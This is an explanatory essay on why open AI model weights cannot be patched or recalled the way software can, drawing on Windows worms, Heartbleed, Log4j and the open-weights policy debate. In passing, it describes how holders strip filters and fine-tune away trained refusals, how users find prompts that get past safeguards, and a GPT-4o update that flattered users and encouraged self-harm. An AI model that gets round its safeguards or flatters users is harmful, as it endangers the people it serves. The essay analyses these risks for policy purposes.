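# Repairing after release: software updates and open AI model weights

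## Software patches, model weights and the argument for repairing later

Software makers have long sold products with security flaws and fixed them later, because they can send the fix to copies that customers already use. A developer who lets anyone download an AI model cannot update or recall those copies, and the people who hold them can remove the protections that came with them. Researchers, companies and governments have argued since at least 2019 over whether the history of software repair is still a good reason to release AI models now and make them safe later. That year OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2, and both OpenAI and its critics used terms from computer security to argue their case.

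### Patches and update channels

A patch is a change to a program, sent out after release, that removes a flaw. Suppose a mail program opens attachments without asking, and an attacker uses this to run his own code on other people's machines. The maker's programmers find the lines responsible, rewrite them, test the result and release the patch. Customers who install it can keep using the program without the flaw.

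The update channel is how a maker's fix reaches copies already in use. It can be a disk in the post, a download page, or a service that automatically finds and installs new versions, which most desktop systems now have. Websites have the simplest channel, because the program runs on the owner's machines and a fix takes effect for every visitor at once.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain why repairing software after release works so well. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely and is easy to distribute. Security researchers therefore commonly publish the flaws they find, after warning the maker and giving it time to prepare a fix.

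### Weights, and where they sit

A large AI model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called the model weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model does its tasks well. The trained weights then determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Anyone who has the weights and a description of the model's structure can run the model, because the remaining code is easy to write.

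Model weights cost far more to make than to copy. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) put the cost of training the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 at between $1.7 million and $3.4 million. The weights took up about 129 gigabytes, and anyone could rent processors to run the model for about $4 an hour.

Weights are also harder to repair than ordinary code. A programmer can read code and find the faulty line, but nobody can yet do this with a model's billions of weights, so when a model misbehaves, its developer may be unable to locate the fault.

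A hosted model's weights stay on computers that the developer controls or supervises, and users reach the model over the internet through an app or an API. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. People often call such models "open source", but the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two terms because most developers who publish weights keep back the training code and data, and some attach restrictive licences. The licence makes little difference to repair. Meta at first gave the weights of LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2, only to researchers it approved case by case, but a leaked copy was on the public internet within about a week.

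In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI hosted the model, so it was able to restore the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published for download a few months later and could not have withdrawn in the same way.

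### Two kinds of safeguard

A safeguard is anything meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Some safeguards are outside the model, such as a filter that checks each question before the model receives it, another that checks the answer, and staff who watch for abuse and close accounts. Developers build others into the weights by training the model further until it refuses dangerous requests.

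On a hosted model, filters and trained safeguards back each other up, and users cannot remove either. Someone who has the weights can get around both. Filters are extra steps in the code that runs the model, as Seger and colleagues explain, and they leave the model itself unchanged, so a holder can avoid them by running the model with other code. Holders can also remove trained safeguards, since enough further training on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model, according to Casper and colleagues. A model's tamper resistance is how much effort this takes, and a developer can try to raise it before release.

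Hosted models can also be misused. Users find prompts that get past the safeguards, and some hosts let customers train a model further on their own data, which can weaken its refusals. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published a report on open weights. According to its chapter *Public Safety*, a host can screen the data that customers send and mix safety examples into the further training, but neither measure works reliably once the weights are public.

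### The argument for repairing later

The repair-later argument is that people secured the internet after it had spread, so developers can release AI now and make it safe afterwards. Much of this argument is true.

The internet's early users were mostly academics and engineers, and its designers assumed they would act in good faith. In 1988 a graduate student released a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. He meant it to be harmless, but it spread far more aggressively than he expected. In Boston Review, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain describes the obstacles engineers faced in dealing with such attacks. Users of university workstations could write or install any code they liked, no single owner could order a redesign, and a real cure would have required drastic changes throughout the network. He judges that such changes would have been wildly out of proportion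 to the threat as people then saw it, and he finds no record that anyone considered them.

The engineers accepted the risk. The network's openness let the worm in, but it also let many people invent things that no central planner would have commissioned. Later writers call the engineers' approach the procrastination principle, which means building something simple and open and leaving most problems until they arise. Firewalls, encrypted web connections and routine patching followed, largely in response to attacks. If the designers had insisted on security first, they might have built a safer network that far fewer people found useful.

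Open-weight models bring similar benefits. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that a hospital or bank can run such a model on its own machines and keep confidential records in-house. Scientists can repeat an experiment on the same model years later, whereas companies that host models regularly retire them. Developers can also fine-tune a model, training it further on a smaller set of data, which they have done to improve performance in languages that the original makers neglected. People outside the large companies gain a say in what counts as acceptable model behaviour, and many more people can look for flaws, as they do with open-source software.

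A defender of early release can add that the harms are harder to document than the benefits. Kapoor and colleagues ask for evidence of marginal risk, the risk an open-weight model adds to what people could already do with a search engine or a hosted model. A model that recites facts about a virus adds little if an encyclopedia has the same facts. Stanford CRFM's summary of that work, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), reports that the researchers checked seven studies of misuse, on subjects from biological weapons to voice-cloning scams, and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. It adds that those studies are insufficient on their own to show an increased risk, though the gaps do not make them wrong.

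That finding is dated. It concerns studies of models from 2023 and earlier, and Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help towards a biological weapon. The demand for a comparison is still valid, as is the historical point that early insecurity did not ruin the internet. But the argument assumes that people will be able to repair AI models as they repaired software.

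### Four conditions for repair

Repair after release depends on four things, and software at its best has had all of them:

1. A fix exists. *A programmer rewrites the faulty lines and the flaw is gone.*
2. The fix can reach the copies. *A web browser fetches the new version the next time it starts.*
3. Holders will accept it. *A shopkeeper updates her till because a thief would otherwise empty it.*
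4. Harm done before the fix arrives is limited and recoverable. *An office that loses its files to a virus restores them from last night's backup.*

Ordinary software often goes unpatched. Seger and colleagues note from earlier research that people who build on open-source code fail to install patches more often than not. Many users don't know their version is out of date, and sometimes the new version does not work with other programs on the machine. But these problems come from inattention or inconvenience, and software makers have found ways to reduce them.

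The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better and safer version, and many people will move to it, but the developer has no update channel for replacing the old copies. If the sites that distribute the weights cooperate, the developer can stop further downloads from those sites, but Kapoor and colleagues observe that people who already have copies can keep sharing them directly with one another.

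The two cases differ most in whether users will accept the repair. A software patch protects the person who installs it, while a safety update to a model usually takes an ability away from that person to protect somebody else. Seger and colleagues note that people who use an image generator to make nude art have a reason to stay on the old version, and even to keep quiet about its flaws. Someone who wants the model for an attack has a stronger reason still. If one holder in a hundred refuses a software patch, the other ninety-nine are still safer, but the same refusal rate could defeat a model update, because the one who refuses may be the only one planning an attack.

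### How the contrast entered the debate

In 2020, soon after the dispute over GPT-2 began, Shevlane and Dafoe contrasted software with AI. OpenAI had described its staged release of GPT-2 as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the practice of telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Others drew on the same tradition of disclosing software flaws to argue for publishing at once, saying that attackers would build such a model anyway and defenders needed it to study. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether either side was justified in comparing AI to software. They reasoned that publication helps defenders only where an effective solution is available and can spread without great cost or difficulty. Those tests are close to the first three conditions above.

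Some security flaws are hard to patch. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only simple and complete remedy was to abandon master-key systems, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Shevlane and Dafoe feared that AI would resemble locks more than software, because AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and no patch can change people's habit of recognising each other by voice. This early contrast between AI and software concerned the targets of misuse, not the recall of weights. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

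In 2023, Seger and colleagues moved the discussion to the model itself, writing that open release has no "undo" function. They also doubted that complete fixes would be available, because developers understand too little about how models work inside and because language models cannot reliably distinguish legitimate instructions from those an attacker has planted in a text. They granted that open release had done more good than harm for most software and most AI up to then. Their recommendation that developers not open models at first applied only to some highly capable future models.

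People who give more weight to the benefits of openness accept the same fact. Kapoor and colleagues state flatly in their 2024 paper on open foundation models that the release of weights is irreversible. The paper's 25 authors included staff of Meta, GitHub, Hugging Face (the main site for sharing models) and Mozilla, which all have a stake in openness. NTIA (2024) likewise concluded that a release "cannot feasibly be reversed", yet it came out in support of open weights on 30 July 2024. Its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* compares three courses: restricting the weights of powerful models, watching the field while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. The agency advised the government to monitor open models rather than restrict them.

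By then the disagreement was about how much it should matter that a release cannot be undone. Monitoring makes sense if danger grows gradually from one model to the next, because the warning from one release can inform the decision on the next. It helps much less if a single release crosses a dangerous threshold, since the government would learn of the problem after copies were already out.

In the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues write that nobody can roll back all existing copies of published weights. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which makes it considerably harder for casual misusers to get, but a determined person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. Developers who run a model on their own servers can give a fix to every user at once, while open-weight developers cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt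 theirs.

The same authors qualify the appeal to marginal risk. Each release may add only a little to the risk from existing models, but a series of such releases can add up to a large increase. They also estimate that open-weight models trailed the best closed models, most of which are hosted, by less than a year on prominent benchmarks. Defenders can use the time between a capability's appearance in hosted models and its appearance in open-weight ones to prepare for a release that nobody will be able to take back.

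## Windows worms and the rise of automatic updates

Microsoft could write fixes for Windows but could not recall the copies it had sold, just as a developer cannot recall published weights. In 2001, customers usually had to find, download and install each fix themselves. Between 2001 and 2003, three worms spread through flaws that Microsoft had already patched, and the company gradually took over most of the work of updating Windows from its customers.

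### Three worms, each later than its patch

Worms of this kind find new victims by trying internet addresses, many of them at random. Researchers can estimate how far a worm has spread by watching a large block of unused addresses, which receive little legitimate traffic. Moore, Shannon and claffy measured the first of the three worms this way in *Code-Red*, and Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) used similar monitors for the second in *Inside the Slammer Worm*.

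| Worm | Patch | Worm | Days between | Machines infected | Initial doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | 18 June 2001 | 19 July 2001 (a slow version appeared on 12 July) | 31 | More than 359,000 in under 14 hours | 37 minutes |
| Slammer | 24 July 2002 | 25 January 2003 | 185 | At least 75,000, most of them within 10 minutes | 8.5 seconds |
| Blaster | 16 July 2003 | 11 August 2003 | 26 | More than 100,000 in the first week, possibly millions in all | About 9 minutes |

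Code Red exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. One component set aside a fixed amount of memory for an incoming request but did not check the request's length. An attacker could send an overlong request, and the excess overwrote neighbouring memory with instructions that the machine then ran. In a bulletin dated 18 June, Microsoft (2001) published a patch and urged administrators to install it immediately, though Moore and colleagues date the patch to 26 June. Administrators had to know about the bulletin, pick the right file for their version of Windows and run it on each server. Microsoft recommended finding other security patches through a keyword search of its download site.

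The first version of the worm spread slowly because a programming mistake made every copy work through the same list of addresses, so copies kept reaching machines that others had already tried. The corrected version infected more than 2,000 machines a minute at its peak. Its author had programmed it to stop spreading at midnight and start again on the first of the next month, which gave owners almost two weeks to act.

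Moore and colleagues used the pause to see how people respond to a danger they have heard about. From 24 July they checked 10,000 randomly chosen infected machines each day to see whether the owner had installed the patch. Newspapers and television were covering the worm heavily and predicting its return, yet the number of patched machines rose by only about 1.5% a day until the end of July. The patched share went from 32% to 64% only after the worm came back on 1 August.

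Many owners probably did not know they had anything to patch. The number of infected machines rose sharply at around eight in the morning, local time, and fell as people went home, which is not how production web servers behave. Moore and colleagues suspected that these were office computers whose users did not know they were running a web server. Language also affected patching. By 14 August, owners in Britain had patched about two thirds of the infected machines there, compared with 13% in China. Some machines caught the worm while their owners were installing the patch. The networks with the most infected machines belonged to Microsoft.

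Slammer attacked a Microsoft database program, SQL Server 2000, and a smaller version of it that came inside other products. According to Computerworld's *Worst Windows Flaws Past Decade*, some home users did not know they had the smaller version. The worm fitted into one small packet, and an infected machine could send copies without waiting for a reply, so only its connection speed limited how fast it sent them. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) measured its doubling time at 8.5 seconds in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*. Many sites began blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, but by then it had infected almost every vulnerable machine. The flood of packets put some bank cash machines out of service, disrupted an emergency call centre near Seattle and led to cancelled flights.

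Administrators had six months to prevent this, but the patch was awkward to install. Microsoft (2002) had designed it for machines that already had an earlier package of updates, and administrators had to install a separate fix first. Those who installed the two in the wrong order would later see a prompt asking whether to overwrite some files, and had to answer no to keep the repair. Microsoft clarified the order in its bulletin on 31 January 2003, six days after the worm appeared.

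Blaster exploited a flaw in Windows itself, so far more people were exposed. Donelan's *A large-scale view of recent worm attacks* lists two alerts from the US Department of Homeland Security and two from CERT, a computer emergency centre at Carnegie Mellon University, all issued between the release of the patch and the release of the worm. Ten days after the patch came out, a researcher published working attack code, which the worm's author copied. Marty Lindner of CERT explained in eWeek's *Blaster Worm on the Move* that infected home users could not get enough bandwidth to download the patch.

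The worm's author also aimed it at the update channel by programming infected machines to flood windowsupdate.com with traffic from the following Saturday. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Blaster Worm Update* (2003) noted that Windows usually fetched automatic updates from a different address, so they would probably keep working. It also reported more than 150,000 infected machines and warned that the true figure was probably much higher. Microsoft later reported that its removal tool had cleaned 8 million computers in January 2004, and nobody has fully explained the gap between that figure and the monitors' counts.

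### Microsoft's response, 2002 to 2004

Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, had already reacted to Code Red by sending all employees a memo called "Trustworthy Computing" on 15 January 2002. The memo made security the company's highest priority. Security was now to take precedence over features when Microsoft designed software (Cherry, 2002, *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*). Gates wanted Microsoft's products to be as reliable and secure as electricity, water and the telephone (Microsoft, 2012). That February, 7,000 Microsoft programmers would stop development for security training, according to a slide in USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)* that cites the New York Times.

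Observers were sceptical of the initiative. By Cherry's count it was Microsoft's third on security in a year, though he thought it more likely to succeed because it came from the company's leadership. Dan Kusnetzky, an analyst at the research firm IDC, complained in Swoyer's *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative* (2002) that Microsoft had patched one program after another without reconsidering the design that let attackers in. The memo could also do little for software that customers already had. Slammer struck a year later, through a program that Microsoft had released in 2000.

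In October 2003, two months after Blaster, Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, announced that the company would release patches once a month except in emergencies. He called the previous timetable "very unpredictable" (Naraine, 2003, *No More Weekly Microsoft Patches*). The first monthly batch came out on 15 October, and Microsoft settled on the second Tuesday of each month, soon known as Patch Tuesday. A fixed date let administrators reserve staff and test machines in advance. Before that, a consultant such as Jason Harrison in North Carolina had to drop his other work when a worm appeared. He says in CRN's *Microsoft Launches Security Offensive* that he needed four days to take the Blaster patch to all his customers.

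Not everyone thought the schedule was important. Redmond Channel Partner's *Ballmer Speech Short on New Approaches* (2003) pointed out that Microsoft had long been releasing patches on Wednesday evenings and often went weeks without one, so the timing hardly changed. Under a monthly cycle, a finished fix may wait for weeks, and when it comes out attackers can compare the old and new files to find the flaw. The schedule made installing patches easier to plan, but people still had to install them.

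Ballmer said that patches were only part of the solution. Microsoft added another part with Windows XP Service Pack 2, a free package of updates that it sent to computer makers on 6 August 2004 (Microsoft, 2004). Windows XP already had a firewall, but most owners had never switched it on. The service pack turned it on by default. The firewall blocked incoming connections that the machine had not initiated, which Blaster had used to spread. It could therefore protect a machine even if its owner had not installed the latest patch.

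Service Pack 2 also changed how fixes arrived. Bowser (2004) told colleagues at MIT in *Microsoft releases SP2 for Windows XP* that Microsoft was sending a service pack through its Automatic Updates service for the first time. Keizer (2004), in *Microsoft releases Windows XP2 to manufacturing*, reports that the company asked people to let Automatic Updates deliver the 80-megabyte file rather than download it themselves. A setup screen recommended automatic updating, and a new Security Center warned owners who had turned it off.

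Microsoft still asked users before installing the package. Microsoft's *Temporarily Disabling Delivery of Windows XP Service Pack 2 Through Windows Update* (2004) describes a message that appeared after the download, and installation did not begin until the user clicked on it. Organisations could use a "blocker" to delay delivery for some months while they checked that their own programs still worked, which MIT advised its administrators to do.

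### How an automatic update works

Later systems removed most of the remaining steps for the user. Products differ in the details, but the usual sequence is this:

1. *The machine asks for news.* A small program contacts the maker's server, typically once or several times a day, and reports which version it has. The server replies that the version is current or offers a newer one.
2. *The maker signs the fix.* Using a secret key, the maker computes a digital signature, a string of characters that depends on every byte of the file. Nobody without the key can produce a valid signature for a different file.
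3. *The machine checks the signature.* It uses a matching public key that came with the original software. If anyone has altered the file on the way, the check fails and the machine discards it. Without this step, someone who controlled a café's wireless network could send his own program to every laptop in the room and call it an update.
4. *The fix goes to a few machines first.* The maker might offer it to one in a hundred, watch for crashes and complaints, and then widen the release.
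5. *The maker rolls back a bad fix.* It stops offering the file and instructs the machines that have it to restore the previous version. This also brings back the old flaw, so the maker has to hurry out a corrected patch.

Skipping the fourth step can cause widespread failures. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to all its customers at once, and about 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. The company withdrew the file in little more than an hour, but machines that could not start were unable to download the correction, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand. The signature also proves only that the file came from the maker. In 2020 investigators found that intruders had broken into the software company SolarWinds and added their own code to an update before the company signed it, and thousands of customers had installed it.

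Automatic updates depend on a program that keeps contacting its maker. A file of model weights does not do this, and anyone who has the file could bypass an update check the same way they could bypass a filter.

### What automation changed

Researchers could measure the effect in web browsers, because several makers were updating similar products in different ways. In *Why Silent Updates Boost Security* (2009), Duebendorfer and Frei used Google's web server logs. A browser reports its version number whenever it requests a page, so the logs showed what share of each browser's users had the newest release on each day after it came out.

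Chrome downloaded new versions without asking and applied them when the browser restarted, as Computerwoche's *Apple, Opera slammed over browser patch regimes* describes. After 21 days, 97% of its users had the latest version. Firefox, which found updates by itself but prompted users to install them, reached 85%, according to InternetNews' *Google Chrome wins browser updating race* (2009). Opera, whose users had to reinstall the whole program, did worse. According to The Register (2009), an earlier study by Frei and Duebendorfer with Bernhard Plattner found that ease of use mattered far more in whether people updated than how threatened they felt.

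Dark Reading's *Google Chrome Update Scheme Beats Firefox, Safari, Opera* raises the objection that Duebendorfer worked for Google, but does not treat this as invalidating the result. Chrome was also less than a year old, and its first users may have been unusually keen on new software. But Chrome updated without any action from the user, so their keenness matters little. Had Windows owners patched at Chrome's pace in 2003, nearly all of them would have had the Blaster fix before the worm appeared.

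Organisations are much slower to patch. The telecommunications company Verizon publishes a yearly study of security breaches, which tracks flaws that the US government lists as known to be used by attackers. According to SecurityWeek (2026), the median time to patch such a flaw fully was 43 days in 2025, up from 32 the year before, and organisations fully patched only 26% of the flaws, down from 38%. The median organisation also had 50% more of these flaws to deal with. Attackers now get in through software flaws in 31% of the cases Verizon analysed, and through stolen passwords in 13%, according to Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026).

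*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) explains that the patching data come from more than a billion records supplied by the security company Qualys. Qualys has an interest in the subject because it sells tools for managing software flaws. "Fully" is also a strict standard, because one forgotten server is enough to miss it. Even so, 43 days is longer than the interval between patch and worm for either Code Red or Blaster. Many organisations could install updates automatically but choose not to on important machines, because a bad patch could stop a factory or a payroll and they want to test it first.

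### WannaCry

The WannaCry worm showed in 2017 how much harm this delay could do. On 14 March Microsoft patched a flaw in Windows file sharing. The US National Security Agency had already built a tool to exploit the flaw. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published that tool in April, and on 12 May someone released WannaCry, which used it. The worm encrypted the files on each machine it reached and demanded a ransom of $300 or more. Europol, the European Union's police agency, soon estimated that it had infected more than 200,000 machines in some 150 countries. In England hospitals turned patients away, and the health service later estimated that it had cancelled about 19,000 appointments.

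The patch was 59 days old when the worm began to spread. It protected machines against the worm's method of spreading, and home computers with automatic updates turned on had usually installed it weeks earlier. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so their owners could have installed the patch for free.

Other machines ran systems too old to receive regular updates. Microsoft had stopped supporting Windows XP in April 2014, after more than twelve years, and then supplied new fixes only to customers who paid for them. Some hospitals and factories kept it because expensive equipment depended on it. When WannaCry broke out, Microsoft released a free patch for Windows XP within about a day. The company could still repair the old system but had chosen to stop doing so routinely, as makers eventually do with old products. The patch also came too late for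 machines that the worm had already reached. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, did more than the patch to halt the outbreak that day by registering an unclaimed web address he found in the worm's code. New copies of the worm shut down when they got an answer from that address.

### What the channel contributed, and what the years without it cost

Microsoft's patches worked against all four worms. Automatic updates helped by delivering them to machines whose owners had never heard of the flaw, including people like the office workers who were running a web server without knowing it. Microsoft could do this because it had written both the fix and the program on the customer's machine that fetched and installed it. Customers mostly accepted the arrangement because the fix protected them.

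A week after Blaster appeared, an unknown programmer tried to repair other people's machines without authority by releasing a second worm, Welchia. It entered through the same flaw and tried to install Microsoft's patch, but it also caused significant damage.

Moore and colleagues cite an estimate of $2.6 billion for the cost of Code Red and an unrelated worm that used the same flaw a few weeks later. Nineteen research universities spent an average of almost $300,000 each over five weeks recovering from Blaster and its variants. In August and September 2004, a year after Blaster's release, infected machines were still active on roughly 90,000 local networks, even though millions of people had downloaded the removal tool.

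The damage could easily have been greater. Restarting a machine removed Code Red, though it didn't prevent reinfection, and Slammer did harm only through the traffic it generated. Moore and colleagues thought Slammer's effects would probably have been far more severe if it had carried a malicious payload. Microsoft and its customers had several years to learn how to deliver patches partly because the people who wrote the worst early worms had not set out to destroy data. By the time WannaCry encrypted files for ransom, Windows had been downloading its own patches for more than a decade.

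## Heartbleed and the open-source argument for open weights

Nobody controls open-source software the way Microsoft controls Windows, because anyone may read its code, change it and pass it on. Its developers often don't know who has copies, and other companies build the code into their products. Programmers have still repaired serious flaws in it many times. Defenders of open-weight models cite this record because published weights, like published code, spread beyond their makers' control. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw, and the 2021 flaw in Log4j are good cases for checking the comparison, since researchers measured the Heartbleed repair closely and a government board reviewed the Log4j repair.

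### The Heartbleed flaw

OpenSSL is a free library of code that other programs use to encrypt traffic between computers. Websites need encryption so that nobody along the route can read a password or card number. The project began in 1998, and by 2014 the two most common web server programs, Apache and Nginx, relied on it.

At the end of 2011 the project added a feature called the heartbeat. One computer sends another a short piece of text, and the other sends it back to confirm that the connection still works. The message also contains a number giving the length of the text. OpenSSL's code used this number without checking it against the text that had arrived. An attacker could send a single letter and give its length as 64,000, and the server would reply with the letter and whatever lay next to it in memory, up to about 64 kilobytes. That memory might contain other visitors' passwords,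 or the site's private key, the secret number a site uses to prove its identity to a browser. Code Red had exploited a similar unchecked length in 2001, but to write to a server's memory rather than read it.

Robin Seggelmann, who wrote the feature, told reporters that the OpenSSL developer who reviewed his code had also overlooked the missing check, according to The Register (2014). The flawed version came out in March 2012, and websites used it for two years.

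Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues reconstruct the discovery in *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014). Neel Mehta, a security employee at Google, found the flaw on 21 March 2014, and Google repaired its own servers the same day. Google told the OpenSSL team on 1 April. The security firm Codenomicon independently found the flaw a day later. On 7 April OpenSSL released a corrected version, which discards any heartbeat message whose stated length is greater than the length of its text. In its advisory, OpenSSL (2014) thanked Mehta for discovering the flaw, and Adam Langley and Bodo Moeller for preparing the fix.

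Volunteers did most of the maintenance on this code. Steve Marquess, who ran the foundation that handled the project's money, told LinuxInsider that most of the developers worked on it part-time and had full-time jobs elsewhere, and that the project had received less than $2,000 in donations the previous year. According to ITPro's *OpenSSL founder warns more support and funding needed to prevent another Heartbleed*, he wrote that the project had one full-time employee and needed about six. The volunteers published a repair within a week of hearing about the flaw, but paid security staff at other companies had found it.

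### Who patched, and who replaced their keys

Nobody had counted the vulnerable sites before the announcement, so Durumeric and colleagues estimated the number afterwards. Among the million most popular websites, they considered those that offered encrypted connections. Two days after the announcement, 60% of these supported the heartbeat, and 91% of that group ran server software known to have the flaw, so at most about 55% of the sites had been vulnerable. OpenSSL had introduced the heartbeat together with two newer encryption standards, so the researchers based their lower limit on sites that supported those standards. An earlier survey had found the standards on about a third of encrypted sites, and nearly three quarters of that third ran affected software, which gives 24%.

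Large sites repaired the flaw quickly. At least 44 of the 100 most popular had been vulnerable, and after 22 hours only five still were. Every site in the top 500 had the fix within two days. Among all encrypted sites in the top million, 11% were still vulnerable after two days and 3% almost two months later. Most of the improvement came in the first two weeks. The scanner missed some vulnerable machines, perhaps one in ten, so the true numbers of vulnerable sites were slightly higher.

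Patching depended heavily on a few companies. Two days after the announcement, ten networks, most of them owned by hosting or cloud companies, accounted for more than half of the vulnerable machines on the internet. In late April three hosting companies patched many of their systems, and the vulnerable share of all encrypted servers fell from 4.6% to 2.6% in one day. The researchers also found the flaw in more than 70 kinds of devices and software packages, including printers, security cameras and a till system for pizza shops.

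OpenSSL had no update channel that reached all these owners, so Durumeric and colleagues tried writing to them. Three weeks after the announcement, they began contacting the operators of machines that were still vulnerable. They did this in two waves so that they could compare operators they had told with operators they had not. Patching was 47% higher among those who received the message. Many owners were evidently willing to patch but had not got round to it or had not known they needed to.

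Installing the patch stopped further leaks, but an attacker who had already copied a site's key could still use it. Each site also had a certificate, a file in which a trusted company vouches that a key belongs to a particular site. To be safe, a site had to create a new key, get a new certificate for it, and revoke the old certificate so that browsers would stop accepting it. Of the popular sites that were still vulnerable after two days, 73% installed the patch within a month, but only 10% replaced their certificates. Of the sites that replaced them, 14% kept the old key, so the new certificate gave them no protection, and only 19% revoked the old certificate.

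*Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (2014) counted all vulnerable certificates and found a somewhat better response. Three weeks after the announcement, owners had yet to reissue over 73% of them and had yet to revoke over 87%. The difference probably comes from the most careful sites, which patched and replaced their keys within two days and so are not in the group that Durumeric and colleagues followed.

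Durumeric and colleagues can't tell how many keys attackers stole, because the attack left no trace on the server. In traffic records from four sites, they found no attempted attacks before the announcement, but attempts began within a day of it and eventually came from almost 700 sources. The researchers suspect that operators skipped the new certificates because the danger seemed less definite than that of an unpatched server. A site's owner knew that an unpatched server was leaking, but could only guess whether somebody had taken the key.

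### Log4j and the copies nobody had listed

Heartbleed was fairly easy to track, since researchers could test a web server from outside. The flaw in Log4j was much harder to find. Programs commonly keep a log of events such as failed logins, and Log4j is a free open-source component that does this for Java programs. In 2013 its developers accepted a contributor's feature that let Log4j look up data at an address in the text it was recording. An attacker could type a specially written address into a login box. When the program recorded the failed login, Log4j contacted the attacker's machine and could run code it found there.

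An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported this flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports the project, on 24 November 2021. The feature had been in the code for eight years. Somebody else revealed the flaw before Apache had a fix ready to release, so defenders had to hurry.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the first report by a US panel of officials and industry experts, describes organisations searching their own systems to find where they used Log4j. Developers had built it into thousands of other software packages, and there was no list of them. A company's payroll system might contain Log4j without anyone on staff having heard of it. The company then had to wait for the system's maker to issue an update, and installing that update could interrupt the business. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on the response.

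The Board called Log4j an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in systems for perhaps a decade or longer. It also found less exploitation than many experts had predicted, and as of July 2022 it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through the flaw. The evidence for this was limited, because many organisations did not record such attacks and reporting was voluntary. Apache had written a good repair and almost every owner wanted it, so the problem was the second of the four conditions for repair, reaching the copies.

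### Many eyes

In the late 1990s, the programmer Eric Raymond gave the usual argument for the safety of open code: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". If thousands of people can read a program, one of them will notice the mistake, and someone will know how to fix it. Makers of closed software must rely on their own staff to find mistakes, while attackers can often find them without the source code.

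ADTmag's *Learning from Heartbleed* (2014) argues that the episode bore out the slogan, although it raised serious questions about what users of free software owe to it. That is a fair account of how Heartbleed ended, but anyone could have read the faulty lines for two years, and Log4j's for eight. Publishing code lets people inspect it but doesn't give them a reason to, and most companies that used OpenSSL assumed that somebody else was checking.

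After Heartbleed, an industry fund run by the Linux Foundation helped by paying two of OpenSSL's main developers and bringing the team together for its first meeting in 15 years. More recently, AI systems have begun to review some of the code. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, by the security expert Schneier (2026), reports that in January 2026 the OpenSSL project announced twelve previously unknown flaws, all found by the company AISLE with an AI system. Some of them dated from 1998, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws*. People had missed these mistakes for decades in one of the most closely examined programs in the world, but because the code was open, a small outside company could find them and report them to people who could fix them.

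### The argument moves to AI

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, applied this reasoning to AI in his July 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Meta had just published the weights of Llama 3.1, then its largest model. Zuckerberg expected AI to develop as operating systems had, with Linux, which is open, overtaking closed rivals. He argued that open models should be safer because more people could scrutinise them, and cited the security record of open-source software.

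Zuckerberg also answered people who worried about misuse. If AI was widely available, he wrote, "larger actors can check the power of smaller bad actors" (quoted in Columbia Journalism Review). Unlike the argument about scrutiny, this one relies on defenders having more computers and better staff than attackers, and it does not depend on anyone repairing models. A year later he wrote more cautiously about open-sourcing, as Nolan (2025) reports in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*.

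Industry made the comparison again in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the debut of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had prompted the letter, and the Trump administration was considering action against such models. Google and OpenAI signed later. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August, including Meta, Nvidia, Amazon, the Linux Foundation, and security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Many signatories sell chips, cloud computing or software that people use to run open-weight models.

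The signatories begin with the open-source programmers of the 1980s, whose successors wrote much of the software that now supports the internet. They say open code has proved that transparency can be safer than secrecy, and that AI safety may likewise depend on letting more people test and strengthen models. They argue that being closed does not make a model safe, since intruders can steal it and it can fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that if attackers have advanced AI, defenders need something comparable. The signatories admit that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They conclude that governments should not prohibit open weights, but they do not explain how the kind of repair they praise in open code would work for a model that nobody can recall.

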